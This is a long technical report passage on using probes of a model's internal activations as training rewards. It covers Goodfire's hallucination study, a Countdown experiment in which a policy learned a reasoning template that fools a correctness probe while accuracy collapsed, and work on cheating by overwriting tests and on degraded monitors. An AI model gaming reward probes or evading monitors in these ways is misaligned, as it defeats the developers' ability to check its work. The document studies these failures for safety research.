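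One check is to refit the probe. Researchers collect outputs from the trained policy, label them and fit a new classifier. In the exam example, treating any score of 1 or more as "correct" agrees with the facts 70 per cent of the time at the start and 21 per cent at k = 1000. A refitted classifier would learn that elaborate answers are wrong and reach 93 per cent. If refitting works, the activations still carry the information and the old readout had become a poor way of extracting it. If refitting fails with every reasonable design, the information has probably gone. The drawback is that this check requires the labels that the readout was supposed to make unnecessary.

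Refitting can't show whether the model uses what the new probe finds. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the state along both the old direction and the new one. If altering the old direction still changes whether the model commits to an answer, that direction has kept its role, and the fault lies in what activates it. If only the new direction has that effect, the role has moved there. A purely correlational view gives no reason to expect either result. Interventions can also be hard to interpret, as Richmond describes for experiments that remove parts of the brain. When removing a part makes no difference, the part may have been redundant, or another may have taken over its function.

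Researchers can also run frozen and live readers on the same outputs. In an invented example, a live readout rises from 0.40 to 1.60 during training, and the frozen reader gives the new outputs an average of 0.90. The two readers agreed at the start, so 0.50 of the rise comes from different outputs and 0.70 from changes in the representation. This comparison takes little compute and needs no labels, but it can't show whether the outputs are good, since a frozen reader can also give bad outputs high scores. Researchers can use the result to choose a remedy, such as a better-fitted reader or a heavier penalty if the outputs are misleading, and freezing the reader or altering the training method if the representation has changed.

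The historical account is the hardest to test, because past selection leaves no trace beyond the weights. Present selection is easier to observe. A developer could add a little noise to the connections that produce the state, resume training, and see what recovers. If the state regains its response to correct answers, training still maintains that response. If it regains only a high value on everything, training now maintains the high value instead. A role theorist could accept either result without agreeing that history determines content, so the experiment can't settle the dispute between the two accounts.

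None of these measurements shows which account is true, and perhaps no single one is. Baker and colleagues distinguish representations as information, as usable information and as information that the system actually uses. They argue that these notions serve different research projects and that none is more correct than the others. This pluralism fits the engineering well. Someone who uses a probe to sort a fixed archive of statements needs only a correlation that holds across the archive, while someone who uses the same probe as a reward has to know what will happen to the correlation as the policy changes and, if the reader is live, what will happen to the state's role as well.

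## A factuality probe used as the reward for reducing hallucinations

Language models often hallucinate, meaning they fluently state false things, such as a citation to a paper that nobody wrote. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to hallucinate less. The reward came from probes on a frozen copy of the same model, and they call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. The method worked by most of the paper's measures, which raises the question of what the probes were detecting and why training did not make that signal unreliable.

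### How a doubtful claim becomes a reward

To get labels, the researchers gave Gemma about 20,000 questions that need long factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked each one up twice on the web. It marked 65 per cent of them as supported and 23 per cent as unsupported. The rest had too little evidence or received conflicting verdicts. A typical answer contained about 65 claims, of which 15 were unsupported.

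The researchers then fitted four probes to Gemma's activations. The first finds the words that make up a claim, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is false. When this estimate reaches 0.7, the model receives a separate prompt that presents the claim as a possible mistake in a student's work. The model must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a short passage doing so. In one example, an answer credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and the trained model corrected this to seven. The third probe scores corrections by predicting whether Gemini would rate the error as fixed, and the fourth scores retractions by predicting whether Gemini would accept them.

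During training, the frozen copy of Gemma processes each passage and the probes read its activations. The same frozen Gemma, prompted as a judge, also decides whether the passage is legible and whether it is substantive, meaning specific and on topic. In outline,

reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score.

An illegible passage earns a reward of −0.2, and a vague one earns 0. A passage that passes these checks earns the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Maintaining a claim always earns 0.

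Retracting a claim takes less knowledge than correcting it, so a policy could learn to retract everything. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a number λ from the probe's score for a retraction, apply the same limits, and multiply the result by 0.65. At each step they update λ by the rule

λ ← λ + 0.2 · (r − 0.4),

where r is the share of retractions among the well-formed corrections and retractions. If retractions exceed 40 per cent, λ rises and they pay less.

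The method is attractive because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while the web searches alone would have cost $344,000 if Gemini had graded every passage. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to fit the probes. At the same price per search request, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 passages would cost roughly $58,000. Including the labels reduces the saving on a single training run from about ninetyfold to about sixfold, although developers can reuse the probes.

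### Where the 58 per cent comes from

The researchers tested the trained model on 999 new questions. The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer. After 360 training steps, the model made 15.8, a reduction of 10 per cent. If the system also inserts corrections and retractions into the answer while the model is writing it, the number falls to 9.6, a further reduction of 35 per cent of the original total. The model seems to write more cautiously once its own text contains corrections. The inserted passages also correct or retract some of the remaining false claims, which accounts for another 13 per cent. Together these reductions make up the paper's main figure of 58 per cent fewer hallucinations.

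That figure also depends on best-of-32 sampling. The system writes 32 versions of each passage, finds the action that most of them take, and keeps the version with the highest probe score among those that take it. With a single version, the reduction is about 57 per cent.

A developer who deployed the trained model without the monitor would get only the 10-point reduction in false claims. That reduction is a by-product, because the reward scored the corrections and retractions, not the answers themselves. Much of the 35-point reduction doesn't require RLFR training. When the researchers attached the same monitor to the original Gemma and inserted Gemma's own corrections, written without that training, false claims fell by about a quarter.

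The policy made 63.4 claims per answer against 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. It scored within about a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and two points lower on the tenth, a test of general knowledge. Gemini chose its answers over the original's 50.9 per cent of the time.

On the trained policy, with passages inserted, the monitor flagged 56 per cent of the false claims (its recall), and 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were false (its precision). Of the flagged false claims, the best-of-32 system corrected 22 per cent, retracted 36 per cent and mishandled 42 per cent.

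### What "belief" means here

Prasad and colleagues say that their probes read the model's "belief" about whether a claim is true. They chose the probes mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. The probe that classifies claims reached 0.94. They also checked calibration, meaning that about 80 per cent of claims with a score of 0.8 should be false, and looked over the scores on sample texts. These checks compare the probes' scores with Gemini's labels, so in this report's terms the method relies on correlational content.

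"Belief" suggests that the state also has a certain role. A belief that a claim is false should normally make a model less likely to assert it. Yet RLFR is useful because the original Gemma asserts many claims that its own activations mark as doubtful. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a company post about the paper, suggests several reasons, including that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers and that the mechanisms that check facts may be poorly connected to those that write the text. If the connection is poor, the state carries information about truth but lacks much of the role that would make it a belief.

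Gemma's own judgements also convey less information than its activations contain. For each error, the researchers drew 256 passages from the untrained model. A single random passage resolved the error 17 per cent of the time. Choosing a passage with the help of the probes raised this to 34 per cent, while choosing by Gemma's own ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 raised it only to 22 per cent. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than before.

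Some of the advantage may come from computation inside the probes. The probe for corrections is an attention layer with 32 heads, fitted to about 489,000 graded examples. Prasad and colleagues describe their probes as having very low expressive power. That is fair compared with a reward model built from an entire language model, but this probe can combine information from many words in ways that a weighted sum of activations can't. Hewitt and Liang's control task would help show how much of the computation happens in the probe.

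A later Goodfire study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the correlational classification. It distinguishes the concepts a model expresses from those it relies on to produce an output, and classes RLFR as a way of shaping expression. The reward favours passages that the reader scores as successful, whether or not the policy used any internal representation of what is true when writing them.

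### Historical content or a fixed instrument

Prasad and colleagues freeze the reader so that, as Goodfire explains, the policy can raise its score only by changing what it writes. Any unchanging classifier would give this protection, whatever its history, and Prasad and colleagues note that the reader could even be a different model from the policy. The copied states keep whatever functions Gemma's original training gave them, but the reason for freezing them does not depend on the historical account. Prasad and colleagues do make one argument from history, which is that a model that has learned its training data well should have come to represent the hidden variables behind the data, and that factuality is probably among them. This gives them grounds to expect a usable signal, but the labels then determine what the signal counts as representing. The frozen reader is therefore best understood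 as a fixed instrument that the researchers calibrated on one set of texts.

A historical theorist could still point out that fitting selected the probes to track Gemini's verdicts. Suppose an answer correctly names the mayor of a small village, but the only source is a printed book. Gemini finds nothing online and marks the claim as unsupported. After training on enough cases like this, the probe gives high hallucination scores to claims about obscure people, and the policy learns to retract them. Gemini then grades the retractions as successes, so the measured hallucination rate falls even though the system has withdrawn true claims.

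The paper's main results could not reveal an error of this kind, because Gemini both produced the labels and did the evaluation, using the same prompts and search tools. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches. That gives some protection, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

### Looking for outputs that mislead the reader

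With a frozen reader, the expected failure is text that scores well without resolving the error, such as a confident correction that gives specific but wrong names. The paper shows one failed correction that scored 0.785. Gemini graded the policy's passages afresh at several points in training, which is the main check against a general drift towards such text. The results below are averages over three random seeds, with one passage per flagged claim and nothing inserted into the answers.

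| Training step | Flagged false claims corrected | Flagged false claims retracted | Flagged true claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 37.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 0.1% |

The policy first learned to retract claims, and λ then shifted it towards correcting them. Nothing here resembles the collapse in the exam example, although corrections and retractions together fall from 56 to 52 per cent between steps 300 and 360. This would be explained by a shift from retractions to corrections, which are harder but earn more reward, or by a growing number of false corrections that the probe scores as true. The change is small and varies between seeds. Comparing the probe's average score on failed corrections at the two steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

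The last column shows a clearer failure. When the monitor flags a true claim by mistake, the policy should maintain the claim. The original Gemma did so 37 per cent of the time, and the trained policy almost never does. This is unsurprising because maintaining a claim earns 0, while any acceptable correction earns at least 0.1, even when nothing needed correcting. The researchers also fitted the two reward probes only to passages about claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported. A "correction" of a true claim therefore falls outside the probes' reference distribution, and their scores for it have no established meaning. The damage is limited because the monitor wrongly flags only about one true claim per answer. The paper's 13-point figure already accounts for this damage, since it subtracts 5 points for true claims that the policy disputed from about 18 points of resolved errors.

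In about 3 per cent of answers, inserting a mistaken intervention early on also derailed the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy corrected a detail, later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

The best-of-n experiment on the untrained model is another check, because selecting the highest-scoring passages also favors any that the readout wrongly scores highly. Success kept rising up to 256 samples. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports the opposite result in robotics, where selecting actions by a reward based on internal features greatly raised that reward but not the robot's success rate. The RLFR result is encouraging by comparison, but selection can only reveal fairly common failures. Choosing one passage out of 256 can make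 any given passage at most 256 times as likely, a limit that reinforcement learning does not have. A misleading style that began at one in a million would still account for fewer than one selected passage in 3,900.

How much pressure the training applied is hard to judge. The reward included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.02, and the researchers replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty never tied the final policy directly to the original model. The policy still stayed close to the original on ordinary answers, with an average KL divergence of 0.013 to 0.019 per token within factual claims. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the policy than evading the probe, but accept that further optimization might change this.

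### Reusing a probe on a changed model

Keeping a frozen reader after training requires the developer to run two models, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes would work on the trained policy's own activations. In best-of-32 sampling, the system corrected about 23 per cent of flagged false claims and retracted 32 or 33 per cent, whichever model's activations the probes used. This is a fairly weak test, because moving from one passage to the best of 32 had raised total success only from 52 to 55 per cent. Even a badly degraded probe might therefore have lowered total success by only a few points. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

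The monitoring probes give somewhat better evidence. They detected 62 per cent of false claims when run on the original model and 61 per cent when run on the trained policy. However, training never rewarded the policy for lowering these probes' scores.

Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that probes can keep working after larger changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a distilled model, which had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet when the probes were tested on whole groups of prompts held out from the dataset used for fitting, their AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

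A short calculation shows why a large rotation can do so little harm. If the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round, equally wide clouds with centres d standard deviations apart, a probe pointing straight from one centre to the other has AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the clouds rotate by an angle θ and the probe stays fixed, the separation along the probe shrinks to d cos θ. For the distilled Llama model, θ was 35.1 degrees and a freshly fitted probe reached an AUC of 0.93. The formula predicts about 0.89 for the old probe, and Tsatsos measured 0.90. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, more than cos θ predicts, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

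These results don't settle the question for RLFR. Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests, and nobody had used them as rewards. He also left out models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the activations of the available ones were still almost perfectly aligned with those of their base models. If RLFR training also changed its model very little, it is less surprising that its probes survived.

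Showing that a probe still works on a successor model also doesn't establish what it detects. On a second set of prompts, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. They were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and a probe for that appearance can transfer to a successor as well as a probe for harm itself. Thresholds also carried over poorly between prompt sets. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic prompts in the second.

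The model may also stop using information that a probe can still find. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Some reward schemes gave so much reward for answering "derivable" without a proof that the model learned to give this answer even when it was wrong. A linear probe fitted before training could still identify which statements followed when applied to the trained model, so the internal state it read still correlated with derivability but no longer controlled the answer.

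In training that penalised harmful outputs, Fel and colleagues found that rewards from a frozen copy of the initial policy produced less harmful but equally useful models compared with rewards from probes they kept updating. The frozen copy's rewards also left the trained model easier to monitor. In other experiments, letting gradients pass through the probe's score badly degraded the original probe, although newly fitted linear probes could usually recover the concept.

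### Replication and criticism

Goodfire reported reproducing RLFR on Silico, its own training platform, when it announced the product's private beta. This suggests the method can be repeated, but it is not independent confirmation. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a 2026 review that discusses the reproduction, proposes that RLFR succeeded because a model can easily learn to state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance, so honest behaviour that earns a high reward appears early in training. If so, the result would not carry over to tasks where a model rarely succeeds by honest means.

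The review's title refers to a warning among AI safety researchers against training on the tools they use to inspect a model. The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies it to Goodfire's programme and argues that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that using internals in training is an ordinary area of safety research, and that it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helps. A commenter on that post objected less to the research than to Goodfire possibly selling such training to leading AI companies, which need interpretability as an independent test of whether their models are aligned.

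*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* accepts training on internal states if developers hold in reserve other measures that don't share the same weaknesses. RLFR only partly meets this condition. Gemini's grades are separate from the probe scores that the policy optimized, but the probes were trained on those grades, so the manual audit is the most independent check. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a related system for answering questions from retrieved documents. It also uses a frozen reader to penalize likely hallucinations, but combines the penalty with a score for agreement with a reference answer. This gives training a second source of correction, but only for questions that have a reference answer.

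## A correctness probe used as the reward in an arithmetic task

Goodfire's researchers had to rely on Gemini to judge which claims were true. In arithmetic, a short program can check every answer exactly, so researchers can see when a probe's readout is wrong. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded a small model for scoring high on a correctness probe, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Their study is a Stanford course project report that was not peer reviewed. They ran the reward experiment only on a half-billion-parameter model, once from each of two starting points, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

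### The task and the probe

In the Countdown task, the model receives three or four small whole numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For example, 97 − 46 + 11 is a correct answer for the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62. The checking program, or verifier, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, writes its reasoning, then a marker that closes it, and then its answer.

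Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a copy of the model that had already been trained on some worked Countdown examples. They trained it for 100 steps with the verifier's score as the reward, which raised its accuracy on a small test from 29 to 54 per cent. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the closing marker to predict whether the next answer would be correct. On 406 problems outside the training set, the probe reached an AUC of 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe fitted in the same way to the model before verifier training reached 0.90. At random points within the reasoning, the AUC was only 0.56.

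The high AUC is less surprising because the probe reads at the closing marker, by which point the model has often written down an equation and noted that it works. The probe may therefore partly be recognising a finished solution. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found this problem in a logic task, where 56 per cent of the answers stated the correct conclusion before the probe read them. When Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, the AUC was 0.76. On further questions, the model's confidence and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question were compared, the probe still scored the correct one higher 74 per cent of the time. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also reports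 a signal before the answer appears, which grows stronger as the answer approaches. The activations therefore do seem to forecast success to some extent, though probably less well than the AUC of 0.98 suggests.

This reading also fits cases in which the Countdown model wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. In 490 such cases, a probe applied at the start of each answer gave an average score of 0.86 for the correct answer and 0.15 for the wrong one. The score followed the latest answer, and Yeung and Ramaswamy found no sign that the model internally retained the correct one.

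### Information without use

To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, Yeung and Ramaswamy steered the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction at the closing marker, then let it continue. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in a random direction. Compared with a random direction, the probe's direction changed accuracy by −7.2, +2.1 and −3.1 percentage points across three strengths. They concluded that the probe detects correctness but that its direction does not control correctness.

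The probe thus passes the test for information, but there is no evidence that the model uses that information. On a correlational account, the probed state can still represent correctness, since the AUC is the relevant evidence. On a functional-role account, it does not yet qualify, because nobody has shown that the state plays a role related to correctness in the model. Kirin's result on the logic task was similar, since steering along probe-derived directions did not improve the answers.

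However, the steering result doesn't establish that the model makes no use of the information. With 97 problems, each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If the state works like a belief that the equation is correct, raising it should make the model more likely to keep the equation it has, and accuracy might hardly change. A better test of the state's role would count how often the model revises its first answer.

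On a historical theory, verifier training selected the state for tracking correctness only if the state's effects helped the model earn reward. The steering experiment found no such effects, so the rise in AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 isn't enough to show selection. A heart's thump also correlates with its pumping, but evolution didn't select hearts for the noise. Similarly, the state may have become easier to read merely because the model's correct solutions came to resemble one another.

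### The score rises and accuracy falls

Yeung and Ramaswamy next made the probe's score the entire reward and used the verifier only to keep records. The probe was a live reader, since they took its score from a copy of the model that they refreshed each round from the latest checkpoint. One run started from the verifier-trained model and the other from the model before verifier training. They had fit the probe on outputs from the first model but not the second. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, a twentieth of the weight in Goodfire's experiment.

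| Training step | Verifier-trained start: probe score | Verifier-trained start: verifier score | Earlier start: probe score | Earlier start: verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The verifier's average score makes the final models look better than they were, because a readable wrong answer still earns 0.1. If every wrong answer was readable, an average of 0.166 means that (0.166 − 0.1)/0.9, or 7.3 per cent, of the answers were correct. A separate evaluation of the final model from the earlier start also found an accuracy of 7.3 per cent, down from 29 per cent. In the other run, accuracy fell from 55 to 24 per cent. Both runs ended with a probe score of 0.99, so the probe score was almost completely decoupled from accuracy.

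The timing fits a correlational account. In the run that began on the probe's reference distribution, the verifier's score held steady for about 20 steps and fell sharply only after step 40. In the run that began outside it, the score had dropped by a third by step 20. Distance from the starting model doesn't explain this contrast, because at a KL divergence of about 0.2 from the start, the verifier's score was 0.53 in the first run and 0.21 in the second. But there was only one run of each kind, so chance or the models' different levels of skill could explain part of the contrast.

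*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to see why the damage came late. Suppose a readout accepts a share a of the outputs, and a share h of those accepted is wrong. The outputs that are both accepted and correct make up a(1 − h) of the total, and a small change in training alters this by approximately

(1 − h) · Δa − a · Δh.

While acceptance is rising quickly, the first term can outweigh the second, so correctness can improve even as the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs (h) grows. Once nearly every output is accepted, Δa can only be close to zero, and any further increase in h lowers correctness. In the first Countdown run, the probe score could rise by only 0.04 after step 60, while the verifier's score fell by another 0.06.

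This failure was easier because the probe read the model's activations at the closing marker, before the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so those activations depend only on the preceding text, and the reward was the same whatever answer followed. In the verifier-trained model, good reasoning usually led to a correct answer, but the new reward did nothing to maintain that link.

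### The template behind the score

The final model from the earlier start began every solution with "Let me analyze this step by step" or a close variant. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84. Yeung and Ramaswamy measured this style by counting seven markers in the reasoning, including "let me", "therefore", numbered steps and verification phrases such as "this works".

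| | Verifier-trained model | Final model from the earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of markers, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Solutions with at least 3 markers | 15% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions with at least 3 markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation of marker count with correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Solutions with more of these markers were more often correct in the outputs used to fit the probe. According to Yeung and Ramaswamy, the probe learned this association, and the policy then produced the markers without the mathematics. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar exploit of a separate model that scores reasoning steps, in which a neat step-by-step response earned a high score despite a basic error and a wrong answer.

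Their further claim that the probe learned the surface style and not the mathematics is too strong. If marker counts were roughly normally distributed, with equal spread among correct and incorrect solutions, a correlation of 0.32 would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.69. The probe's AUC was 0.98, so it must also have used other information, such as whether the reasoning ended with a completed equation. Training could still inflate the score as long as one part of it was easy to raise. To confirm that this part was the template, one could add the markers to a fixed wrong solution and see how much the score rises. As a related remedy, Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose.

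This is a measured example of the disjunction problem for theories of content. On the original outputs, a high score correlated both with being correct and with looking and ending like a correct solution. The researchers called the state "correct" based on the labels. The policy then produced solutions that looked correct but weren't, and nothing about the original correlation made the readout track correctness in these new cases.

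Since the reader was live, changes in the activations might explain some of the rise in score. A comparison with a frozen reader would show whether they do. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made this comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a larger model, Qwen3-4B, and a coding task where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They penalised answers that a probe flagged as cheating and trained with ten random seeds. The policy first found kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Its activations shifted so that the same text received a lower score only after cheating had become common. If the Countdown runs followed this order, the template appeared before any change in the representation.

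Wong and colleagues also showed why a high AUC before training offers little protection. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. With 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, these monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but if a probe consistently misjudges a certain style, the policy can learn to use that style until the probe is almost always wrong, even if it rarely erred at first.

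### Did the rewarded direction gain a causal role?

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering experiment on the final model from the run that began with the verifier-trained model. They report that the probe's direction had no detectable effect before but had become partly causal. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Steering strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
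|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

Their claim rests on the gap of 8.3 points at strength 1. At double that strength the sign reverses, and the probe's direction does 5.2 points worse than the random one. With about 97 problems, and treating the samples as independent, the standard error of the 8.3-point gap is

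√[(0.253 × 0.747 + 0.170 × 0.830) / 97] ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 points. The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 16 per cent of the time. Trying three strengths makes such a result more likely still. Both conditions used the same problems, so a paired analysis might give a smaller error, but it would need the results for each problem.

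Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the 8.3-point difference lies outside the range of the three earlier differences, −7.2 to +2.1. This is a weak test. If steering did nothing in either model and all six differences varied by chance to a similar degree, each would be equally likely to be the largest, so one of the three new differences would exceed all three earlier ones half the time.

Most of the gap also comes from a poor result for the random direction. The model was correct 23.7 per cent of the time without steering, and steering along the probe's direction raised this by only 1.6 points. As a further control, Yeung and Ramaswamy steered the same model along another direction that correlated with correctness but had not been part of the reward. This had no clear effect, which they take as evidence that only the rewarded direction changed. But the random direction in that experiment gave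 25.8 per cent at strength 1, compared with 17.0 in the earlier one, and the probe's direction had done no better than this higher figure. The evidence for a new causal role is therefore weak, and the claim needs a test with several random directions and many more problems.

If a larger experiment confirmed the effect, it would matter for the functional-role account. Training would have caused a direction that previously only carried information to help produce answers, so a developer couldn't assume that a state found inert before training would stay inert. This change would also have been only a side effect, because the probe's score entered training as a plain number.

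Even in this new role, the state would not represent correctness. A state that stands for "this equation is right" should arise from checking the equation and lead the model to commit to it. The rewarded direction would arise from templated reasoning, whether right or wrong, and pushing it would slightly improve the answer that followed, so it would be more like a control on how the model works than a judgement about its result.

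### Uses that ask less of the probe

The same probe was useful when Yeung and Ramaswamy used it only to select among finished samples. They drew 16 solutions to each problem from the verifier-trained model and kept the one with the highest score, which raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent, a gain of 12.1 points. In a model three times larger, with its own probe, the gain was 8.6 points. When they accepted only solutions that scored above a threshold, about half passed, and 98 per cent of those were correct.

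Selection requires only that the probe rank ordinary outputs of a fixed model reasonably well. These outputs come from the reference distribution, and choosing one of 16 applies only limited optimization pressure. The model also isn't trained on the choice, so rare solutions that fool the probe don't become more common. Selection would work the same whether the state represents correctness or a style that tends to accompany it. In Kirin's experiments, selecting answers by surface features such as length and confidence worked about as well as using a probe, so the probe should be compared with simple alternatives to see whether it is worth using.

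When the probe's score is multiplied by the verifier's, the verifier still largely determines the reward, because a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 however high its probe score. After 100 training steps with this reward, the model's first answer was correct 61.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent after training with the verifier alone. The difference was not statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one sample per problem, but accuracy did not collapse.

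They say the product structurally blocks the earlier failure, but it does so only within limits. If a policy is correct with probability p and every solution has probe score q, its average reward is q(0.1 + 0.9p), assuming all its wrong answers are readable. A policy with p = 0.6 and q = 0.6 earns 0.384. Another that is correct only half the time but always scores 0.99 earns 0.545, so training would move towards it. With a perfect probe score, accuracy could fall to about 32 per cent before the reward dropped below 0.384. The verifier limits the harm from a misleading probe, but the probe's meaning still matters whenever style and accuracy compete.

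Another design used the probe to choose which samples to learn from. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores affected training, with the verifier's score as their reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8 per cent, again not a significant gain, while the average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91. So the probe changed the model's style without damaging its accuracy. Wong and colleagues, who also used a probe to select samples, found that dropping the flagged ones prevented the shift in activations, but the policy still learned forms of cheating that the probe missed.

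*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) applied a filter of this kind to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probe detected reasoning that continued after the model could already give the right answer, and solutions with too much of it received no reward. Parekh and Goyal ran the probe on a permanently frozen copy of the model. On programming problems, it still separated this reasoning from the rest perfectly after training, and an independent language-model judge rated 73 per cent of the solutions free of such padding, up from 49 per cent. Final accuracy on 131 problems was 18.3 per cent with the filter and 21.4 per cent without it, and they ran each condition only once. Here too, the verifier determined which solutions were correct, and the probe could only withhold a reward.

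Yeung and Ramaswamy's last proposal, which they did not test, asks least of the probe. Reinforcement-learning algorithms commonly subtract a baseline from each reward, so that the model learns from whether a sample did better or worse than expected. They would compute the baseline for one sample from the probe's scores on the other samples for the same problem. In the notation used earlier, training changes the probability of each output s by Δπ(s), and subtracting a baseline b changes the effect on average reward by

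−Σ b · Δπ(s) = −b · Σ Δπ(s) = 0,

because probabilities always add up to one and their changes must cancel. The argument requires only that b not depend on the sample being rewarded. A baseline of random numbers would leave the target of training just as it was. A better estimate reduces the noise in each step, and a worse one increases it, but neither gives the policy a reason to raise the probe's score.

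Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested a baseline of this kind on two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They drew two answers to each prompt and used the activations from one to estimate the expected reward for the other. Across six kinds of task with automatic checks, the method outperformed other common ways of setting the baseline, and training was more stable. They kept refitting the probe to recent rewards, so it never had to stay valid for long without new labels.

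Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the less training signal a probe supplies directly, the better the outcome. But the verifier still supplied the reward in every training design that worked or should work, and their comparison can't rule out that simpler explanation. They recommend these designs especially for tasks without a verifier, such as open-ended writing, where an internal readout may be the only signal available. Yet the product and the baseline both need a verifier's score, as did their method of selecting samples during training. Without a verifier, only selection among finished outputs carries over directly, and the developer would still need some labelled examples to fit the probe and check its ranking.

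## Probes used in fine-tuning against toxicity and lying

Programs can't score insults or lies as exactly as they score arithmetic, so developers have more reason to rely on probes to detect them. But training can improve the probe's score while the model keeps insulting or lying. Experiments on both problems suggest that whether this happens depends less on the probe's initial accuracy than on how its score is used in training.

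### Two uses of a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters. They chose a version without alignment training, because the ordinary chat version hardly ever writes anything toxic, and asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled the responses. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the model's activations, averaged over the words of each response, using 500 responses per probe.

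The researchers tried the probes in two kinds of training. One, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model wrote five responses to each comment. The researchers used the response with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest as the rejected answer. They did not use the probe again during training. For comparison, they also built pairs using the text classifier's scores.

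In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce given texts, which here were toxic comments. A developer might want to do this to learn from an unfiltered dataset without picking up its tone. Wehner and Fritz added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = language-modelling loss + λ · g(h),

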